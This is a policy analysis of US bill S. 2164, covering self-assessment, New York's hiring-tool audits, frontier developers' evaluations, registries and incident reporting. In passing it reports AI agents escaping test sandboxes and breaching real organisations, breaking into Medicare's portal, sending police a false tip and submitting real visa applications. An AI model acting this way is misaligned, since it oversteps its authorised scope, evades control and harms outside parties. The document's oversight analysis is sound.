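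Averages are the most misleading of the three. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt is independent, the chance that the model refuses 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker would probably succeed. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests by counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help across a series of attempts. A hiring tool does not need such a strict standard, because one unfair rejection in 100 does not undo the other 99 decisions.

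Averages are an even less reliable guide to the size of a loss. Suppose an agent causes $50 million of damage in one of every 10,000 runs and none in the others. The true average is $5,000 a run. But a test of 300 runs would have a 97% chance of finding no damage, in which case the tester would report an average loss of zero.

More data would eventually correct the error, but only after several disasters. The World Internet Conference therefore recommends different approaches for different harms. It prioritizes a prompt response to harms that are frequent and spread quickly. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it says developers should evaluate capabilities before deployment and set in advance the level of ability that would require stronger safeguards. A retail chain that discovers a biased cut-off in March can lower it and invite the rejected women to apply again, but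 a hospital has no similar remedy for a patient who died while its computers were down.

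## How well does self-assessment work?

S. 2164 requires no independent audit, so the retail chain would test its own résumé tool, and a frontier developer would test any of its models that the bill covered. The bill would work only if companies could find the faults in their own systems and were willing to act on them.

Self-assessment has a mixed record so far. AI developers have found serious problems by testing their own models, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model because of what its tests found. But New York City lets employers decide whether its law on hiring tools applies to them. When researchers checked 391 employers, only 18 had published the kind of audit the law requires, and outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke the law.

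### What a company knows about its own system

The vendor that built the résumé tool has the training data, the code and the results of earlier versions. An outside auditor would have to ask for these and might not know what to ask for. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that employers in New York usually lease their hiring tools, and that neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's training data.

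Outsiders have even more to learn at a frontier developer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind several times about what might slow future progress and was not confident in its final answer.

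A company can also test earlier and more often than an outsider. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes tests that developers run throughout training, while they can still change the model cheaply. An auditor who arrives a week before launch might find a fault only when it would cost far more to fix.

Writing an assessment may also change what designers notice. Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested this in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* with 38 university students who had some knowledge of machine learning. Teams of three or four played staff at a company planning a realistic video chatbot. Half of the teams planned a general-purpose chatbot, and the others planned one that would interview job applicants. Each team had one 80-minute class to complete an assessment template from the Canadian government, the US government's Chief Information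 Officers Council or Microsoft.

Afterwards, half the students named a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent for their product. Of the 19 whose level of concern about generative AI changed, 15 became more concerned. Students also suggested more ways to reduce harm, such as keeping logs that an auditor could check. The template's content mattered. Only the US government's form had a question about children, and several students who used it began to worry about them.

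These results are weak evidence about real companies. Every team completed a template, so there was no comparison group, and discussing the product for 80 minutes might have made the students just as concerned without it. The students also had no bonuses at stake if the launch was delayed.

Canadian federal agencies must already complete a template, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any AI system they propose. The form converts mostly multiple-choice answers into scores, which place the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines what the agency is legally required to do to reduce the risk. S. 2164 has no such levels. Canadian agencies answer the questions themselves, so an agency that wanted fewer duties could look for answers that lowered its score. One confused student suggested letting users go back through the form to see which answers would lower the score. Another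 noticed that the form accepted an agency's in-house procedures without specifying what they had to contain.

All three templates worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot. The Canadian form, for example, has a section on the system's end use, which these teams could not know. Dean Ball's dentist would have had the same trouble.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), law professor Andrew Selbst distinguished two aims of algorithmic impact assessments, which are to make companies consider social harms early and to create records from which policymakers can learn. He thought regulators would have to rely on companies' cooperation, because only the companies have the necessary information. He expected that getting companies to consider harms early would be difficult at first, since they would interpret their duties in ways that protected profits and limited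 liability. He was more hopeful about the records, because even incomplete ones can be useful.

### Reasons not to look

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in 2024 that companies usually "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports her view that this can bias the results and make them hard to apply elsewhere.

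The retail chain could get a mild result without falsifying anything. If its tool treats men and women almost equally for office jobs but not for warehouse jobs, the chain could test the tool only on office applicants, report the result accurately and put off testing it on warehouse applicants until next year.

A company may also prefer not to know whether its tool is biased. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine under the New York law at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination suit can cost much more. Suppose the chain's lawyers think that publishing a bad audit would add a 20% risk of losing a $5 million suit. The expected cost would be $1 million, nearly twice the maximum fine, so the chain would save money by breaking the law even if it were certain to pay the fine.

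### What New York's missing audits can prove

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year. It must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can keep using a tool that does badly in its audit.

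Each employer judges whether the law covers its own tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The chain's tool would be covered if recruiters never read a résumé that scored below 60. If the chain told recruiters to give equal weight to the score and to work experience, the same tool could fall outside the law. An applicant could not know what the chain had told its recruiters.

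In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

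A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. It might also have received a bad result and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public can't tell an employer that broke the law from one that had no duty under it.

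Nobody knows how many of the employers used a covered tool. The 18 reports would mean that 9% had complied if 200 employers used one, but 90% if only 20 did. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, which the researchers had no power to check.

They did find signs that some employers were hiding bad results. The four-fifths rule compares impact ratios with 0.8, and only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These accounts are recollections rather than counts, but they fit the suspiciously good published results.

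The city did little to check whether employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of these may turn out to be lawful, but the department missed most of them, so it was a weak check on employers. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

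DLA Piper, a law firm, also suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings out of court. This is sensible advice to a client, but it means an employer can learn about a problem, and even fix it, without the applicants it rejected ever finding out.

S. 2164 would avoid part of this problem. The chain could not escape the bill's requirements by giving the score less weight, and the FTC's repository would put companies' entries in one place. But a supplier could still claim that it did not expect customers to use its model for hiring, and the FTC would usually have to accept that claim.

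### What the published audits left out

Hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee a meaningful audit. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the Local Law 144 audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure in the earlier study, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single ratio below 0.8 puts it in the 53%.

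Even the good results were doubtful, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an auditor knows that 100 applicants were women and that the tool selected 40 of them. It selected 45% of men, so the impact ratio for women is 40/45, or about 0.89, which looks acceptable. But the auditor doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% (40/150), if the tool rejected them all, to 60% (90/150), if it selected them all. The impact ratio could therefore be as low as 0.59 or as high as 1.33, which would mean the tool favoured women.

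Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the necessary numbers. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants instead had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results would not show how the tool treats people. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so the chain could publish an audit that included none of its own applicants.

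Much of this was legal. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the law leaves auditors to decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this.

Gerchick and colleagues also found one auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Its clients may all have had good tools, or those whose tools failed may not have published their audits. But employers choose their auditors, and an auditor known for failing tools might not get much work.

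### Three decisions by frontier developers

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Supporters of self-assessment hope for this outcome, in which a company's own tests reveal a problem before customers have the model and the company gives up the launch.

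The decision is less reassuring as evidence of how OpenAI usually behaves. About two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face after the company missed or failed to act on warnings, so another failure so soon would have been unusually damaging. The public is also more likely to hear about a launch a company cancels than about a worrying result it decides to accept.

Anthropic's record on detection is worse in one respect. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how the models reached the open internet from test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off, then entered the organisations' real systems. The first incident was in April, about three months before the public learned of it. Anthropic was willing to let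 others see its mistake, and METR is now investigating the incidents. But the mistake was in the test itself, and a developer that assesses only its models and not its testing methods could easily repeat it.

The third decision concerned what Anthropic would do about a danger it had already found. In February 2026, it removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But a promise offers little protection if a company can withdraw it when keeping it would hurt its business.

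Ziosi and colleagues write that in conventional risk management, an organisation decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and then compares its findings with that standard. Anthropic could run excellent tests, find a serious danger and still carry on, because it writes both the standard and the assessment. S. 2164 would not change this, since it sets no minimum safety standard.

### When METR checked Anthropic's figures

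On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports that allow a rare comparison between a developer's assessment and an outsider's. Both concern the risk that AI will automate AI research and that models will then improve faster than anyone can make them safe. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

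Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' findings after reading them, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's threshold has the same weakness as New York's definition of a hiring tool. The company applies a vague term to itself, and another reader can reach a different answer from the same facts.

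METR and Anthropic also produced different figures for the speed of progress. In its safety document for the Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic stated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included unreleased models. METR's margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible. Still, the comparison shows how a company can publish a lower number without dishonesty by leaving out unreleased models.

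Self-assessment can also produce high estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into answering informal polls, and because a programmer writing code 12 times as fast does not make the whole company progress 12 times as fast.

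METR's own estimate might also be too high. The index behind it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Using an independent evaluator does not correct this problem if the evaluator relies on the company's index.

### What an independent auditor could and could not fix

An auditor with no stake in the result would have no reason to leave out the unreleased models or the warehouse applicants. It could also tell the public that a company had seen a bad result and carried on anyway, if its contract let it publish. These advantages are probably greatest where a company knows about a problem but would rather not mention it.

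A New York employer that considers its hiring tool exempt never has to hire an auditor, so better auditors wouldn't help in that case. Wright and colleagues would solve this by changing the law's definition to cover any tool that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to put on it.

Having an outsider instead of an employee run an immature test doesn't improve the test either. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says that results often reveal little beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, says that tests become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together. The public may trust the results of a poor test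 more than they deserve because an outsider ran it.

Limited access is mainly a problem for outsiders rather than employees. New York's auditors often can't examine the vendor's system. METR saw much more at Anthropic but could not publish most of the evidence it found most useful.

Auditors also have to be paid, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who will pay for the work. If the developer pays, the auditor has a reason to please it. Wright and colleagues mention air pollution studies in which researchers found false data from third-party auditors as well as from the polluters. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that every developer pays into. The regulator would then need enough expertise to choose good auditors.

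### How far the evaluator pledges have got

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. They would have the kind of access employees have and could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon made a similar promise. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. By early December, Anthropic had carried out part of its pledge, but there was no public evidence that OpenAI had embedded an evaluator.

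Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

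METR is a more convincing choice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio as another evaluator and said it was in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings.

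The main conflict has been over who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

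Some control is reasonable because an evaluator who works at several developers could carry one company's secrets to another, even by accident. But one person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can be the same information needed to judge the risk.

OpenAI has shown less progress. In October it was still finalising contracts with assessors and promised details within weeks, according to CNBC. It had just fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, embedded evaluators need candid answers from employees, and employees who are afraid to speak probably won't give them.

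METR's November reports are the best indication so far of what deep access can achieve, though they did not result from the pledge. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work had begun well before the pledge. He acknowledged that Anthropic had removed a lot of material and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

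That argument is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the next best thing, a list of the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its readers know that most of the best evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence means.

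## Could reports, a public registry and the FTC keep up with frontier developers?

Even an accurate assessment is of little use if it reaches the government after the developer has moved on to another model. S. 2164 would give the FTC up to two years to write regulations, which would take effect two years after the agency issued them. The FTC would then have 180 days to open the public registry, which the bill calls a repository. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, companies might have no duties under it until 1 July 2031, and the public might not be able to search the registry until late December of that year.

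The FTC could write the rules sooner, because the bill requires it to use the ordinary procedure for federal regulations, which is quicker than the one it normally has to follow for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. But it could not shorten the second two-year period. After that, companies would report yearly, and the FTC would update the registry quarterly but have to review its regulations only once every five years.

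Frontier models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into an index of how capable language models are. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, according to Epoch AI, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 30 times in the four years before companies owed their first reports. A model released the day after a quarterly update could take and lose the lead before the registry listed it.

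This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the last one and does not necessarily bring a new danger. Companies also keep using older models, so a report on last year's model could still describe the one ranking cashiers. The timetable is reasonable for a business like the retail chain, which has probably never assessed a hiring tool and may need two years to learn how. Frontier developers are few and already test their models, so Congress could give them six months.

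### When is a system new?

S. 2164 also requires a report before a company deploys any "new" automated decision system, but it doesn't define "new". For software that changes every few weeks, whether an update counts as a new system could matter more than the yearly deadline.

The chain ranks cashiers with a rented general-purpose model. When the developer replaces that model with a better one under the same product name, the chain may interview a different 50 people even though its instruction hasn't changed. If the replacement makes the ranking a new system, the chain must file another report, and so must every other large employer that uses the model this way. If 4,000 employers each filed after seven updates a year, the FTC would get 28,000 reports, and 50 reviewers would each have to read more than two every working day.

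If replacing the model doesn't count as creating a new system, a developer could do it seven times under one name and report once. The reporting duty would be better if it depended on what had changed. A developer might have to report when a capability evaluation shows a large gain, when it connects an agent to the internet, or when it lifts a restriction on who can use the model. A cheaper version with the same abilities could wait for the yearly report.

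The FTC could probably adopt a definition like this, because the bill lets it set special requirements for particular stages of development and directs it to consider how timely the reported information is. But the definition's usefulness would depend on the quality of the tests, because a developer that stopped a test early could conclude it had nothing new to report.

### Who would use the registry

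The rejected applicant would get the least from the registry. She could learn that the chain uses an automated system in hiring and, if the chain allows appeals, where to file one.

A researcher would get more, because she could download the entries and sort them by company, date and kind of decision. In New York, Wright and colleagues couldn't tell whether a missing audit meant that an employer had broken the law. With a national registry, she could check a software vendor's published customer list for large employers that had no entry. A missing entry would be better evidence of a violation than a missing audit, because fewer employers could claim to be exempt. Where companies had named their sources of data, she could also see how many relied on the same one.

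The FTC would already have the fuller summary reports in a machine-readable format. The registry would mainly bring it help from outsiders, such as a union or a competitor that might notice a company was missing. The bill would also require the FTC to share summary reports privately with the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House science office, and any federal agency that regulates the decision in question. For the chain, those agencies would include the EEOC.

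A registry entry for a frontier model would leave out most of what matters about it. The entry would name the developer, describe a decision such as hiring and list the uses that the developer publicly forbids, but it would not mention whether the model can take over a company's network. Congress could add fields. But some of the missing facts would help attackers, so a frontier registry would need different rules for different facts:

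| Fact about a frontier model | In the S. 2164 registry? | Should the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the developer forbids | Yes, if the developer states them publicly | Yes |
| Which outsiders tested the model | No | Yes |
| That the developer is using it internally | No | Usually, perhaps after a delay |
| How well it did on tests of dangerous abilities | No | As broad levels |
| How the developer protects the model's weights | No | Only in outline |
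| Test questions, working attacks and ways around safeguards | No | No, but the government may need them |

The hardest decision is how much to publish about test results. If a model's high score for hacking is public, a hospital could decide to improve its defences, but a criminal could also learn which model to rent. Publishing only broad levels seems a reasonable compromise. Test questions should stay private, because if they end up in a developer's training data, its next model could score well without being more capable.

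Officials can also keep too much secret. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says the Trump administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, which he thinks overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A registry that published nothing about frontier models would help protect the public from attackers, but it would also spare developers embarrassment.

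### Yearly reports and incident reports

A yearly report records what a company tested and what it expected, whether or not anything went wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as formally notifying a government body about a particular event. Investigators would want both, because the yearly report would show what the developer had believed about its safeguards before they failed. But the timing of the yearly report doesn't depend on when a failure happens.

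In June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI breached the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apparently learned of this in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts 84 days between the breach and the notification. Under S. 2164, a developer that had filed its yearly report on 1 June would not have had to file another until almost a year after the breach. It could have left the breach out of that report too, because the agent wasn't deciding anyone's access to health care.

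A deadline for reporting incidents would have helped only to a limited extent. If a law had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of learning of it, Australia would still have waited roughly seven to eleven weeks.

On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to TechRadar, Anthropic didn't notice for 72 days. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part of the delay, and it favours developers that monitor their agents badly. A law would have to require monitoring as well, because developers don't always find these incidents themselves. CNA's *Trump's AI task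 force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

The law would also have to define an incident. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. It describes a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise limits its operator had set. According to Hoefer, such an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

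This definition covers events that a law about cyberattacks would miss. For example, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Nobody had attacked the model, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised, but a model that was supposed to be working in a test had acted in a real government process.

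The guidance excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. A TechRadar article calls this a blind spot. Its writer's company sells security products, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but the criticism is reasonable. A business whose records an agent has deleted will care little whether somebody tricked the agent. The article also objects that the guidance is written for developers, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October affected an outside party. Victims often have the best evidence, because the agent can't easily alter the logs of a system it doesn't control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists inbound reporting channels among the guidance's recommendations, and a law could likewise let victims report directly to the government.

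The agencies also want reports of near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. If an agent tried to enter 40 accounts it had no permission to use and failed every time, its developer could truthfully state in a yearly report that no breach had occurred. Reporting the attempts would warn other developers before one of their agents succeeded.

Developers have a good reason not to write such reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. The retail chain would have the same worry about its impact assessment. The FTC would be an awkward recipient because it would also bring cases. American aviation avoids this conflict because pilots send their confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power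 to punish them. A frontier law could similarly send reports of near-misses to NIST and reports of actual harm to the FTC.

The Trump administration has not settled on an approach. In October, its new AI task force described reporting incidents as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that don't report. In November, task force officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report more, according to a Bloomberg report in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The task force is considering mandatory reporting. It has 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar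 Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Some state frontier AI laws already set reporting deadlines.

Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Even a report filed within an hour would probably come too late to help the first victim, though it might help later ones.

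### Penalties and state lawsuits

Section 9 of S. 2164 treats a violation of the bill as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. This would give the FTC more power than its general authority, under which it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. Mondaq lists knowingly violating a rule as one of the main grounds for a civil penalty. The FTC would have to show that the company knew it was breaking the rule, or that the circumstances made this obvious.

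The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, which the FTC raised from $51,744 in January 2025. eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* still listed the 2025 figure in July 2026. The FTC Act counts each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so a company that filed one report a year late could owe up to about $19.4 million. For the retail chain, that would be almost 1% of annual sales, enough to get its board's attention. A frontier developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in that much in under nine hours, and it might accept the penalty if it wanted to keep a new model secret from rivals for a few months.

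The penalty could be much larger if the FTC counted each unreported system or affected person as a separate violation. The agency could also ask a court to order the company to comply. Still, a law for frontier developers should probably tie the maximum penalty to revenue.

State attorneys general could sue even if the FTC did nothing. The bill would require them to notify the FTC first where feasible, and the FTC could join the case but not block it. They have shown some willingness to sue frontier developers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in October 2026. That case concerns harm to minors who use ChatGPT.

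A state would start with less information than the FTC. S. 2164 guarantees only certain federal agencies access to the summary reports, although it directs the FTC to coordinate with state regulators. An attorney general who saw only the registry would have to use the state's investigative powers to get the chain's test results.

### What the FTC could do before anyone is hurt

The FTC already has one tool that works quickly and requires no suspicion of lawbreaking. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business. On 28 October 2026, it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and gig workers' pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that they have 45 days to answer, which is slightly less time than a leading AI model usually stays ahead of its rivals.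 The FTC could send similar orders to every frontier developer without waiting for Congress, and ask about models that only employees use.

Such orders work only if the FTC sends them to the right companies. For an earlier pricing study in 2024, it sent orders to eight intermediaries that claimed to use algorithms and consumer data to set prices. The FTC's current leadership complains that the agency "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" because it had not asked the businesses that set the prices. The FTC would make the same mistake if it asked employers how a general-purpose model behaved during training.

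The FTC can also act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, even if the injury hasn't happened yet. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has taken action against companies for failing to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. The FTC could argue that a developer takes an equally unreasonable risk if it tests agents trained to attack networks and doesn't reliably isolate them, and ask a court to stop the tests. This case would be plausible after the Hugging Face incident, but before the first such incident it would have been much harder to prove that injury was likely. The FTC has no power to make a developer wait for approval.

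The FTC has authority over the main frontier developers because they are for-profit companies. It generally has none over nonprofits, government agencies, or the banks and airlines that S. 2164 would leave out. A university that trained a powerful model could fall outside the bill, and so would an army that used one. The FTC can sometimes question organisations that it can't regulate. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* lists major airlines among the recipients of the October orders. The FTC could send them orders because section 6(b) has fewer exemptions than the part of the FTC Act that S. 2164 relies on.

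### Who would understand the reports?

The FTC's experience with data-security cases helps it judge whether a company took reasonable precautions, but not whether a developer's test gave a model enough time or whether finding no problems is evidence that the model is safe.

S. 2164 would create a Bureau of Technology in the FTC and require the FTC chair to appoint at least 50 people to it within two years. The bill's list of suitable backgrounds includes machine learning and information security, but also management, product design and the humanities, so the appointees would not all have to be technologists, let alone security specialists. The chair could appoint 25 more people to the enforcement division but would not have to. The bill only authorises the money, so Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law.

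Fifty people at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, the entire budget of the federal body with the most relevant job, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government set up the center to assess AI models and recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Its British counterpart has a budget about eight times as large, according to the Associated Press.

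The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost his job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

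Congress would not have to duplicate the centre's expertise at the FTC. S. 2164 already tells the FTC to consult NIST's director when it writes the rules and to negotiate cooperation agreements with other agencies. The centre could run the tests, and the FTC could use its legal powers to get access to the models and punish developers that refused. This is a better plan than expecting 50 new FTC employees to match AISI, but the centre would need a permanent director and the freedom to report bad results.

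The government could also rely on the auditors that developers hire. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House said the companies want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing would then have. One answer is that somebody has to check the auditors. New York's enforcement department missed most of the potential problems in the hiring audits it reviewed, so an agency without expertise would be a poor choice for that job too.

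### How far the FTC's priorities can swing

The FTC's conduct in 2026 suggests that it might enforce a civil-rights law reluctantly and a frontier-safety law with more interest.

On 1 July, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs. Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the FTC would consider a company deceptive if it steered a system towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC cited Colorado's AI Act as a state law that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs, and suggested that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. Colorado has since revised the act.

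The software company might find that its résumé tool underrates older women and adjust the scores. If it had told customers that the scores reflected ability alone, the FTC might call the adjustment deceptive. Yet S. 2164 would have the FTC require the chain to try to reduce such a gap. The software company could probably protect itself by disclosing the adjustment. A safeguard against hacking would not need that disclosure if the law firm Spencer Fane is right that the proposal raises no objection to companies that prevent cyberattacks.

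Civil-liberties groups also object to the proposal. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argues that a company doesn't deceive anyone by obeying a state law that protects consumers. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, thinks that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that only Congress can displace the state laws. It also fears that officials could use the vague policy to put informal pressure on developers. EPIC's argument seems right for a company that is open about what it does, but the FTC's theory is more plausible if the company conceals it.

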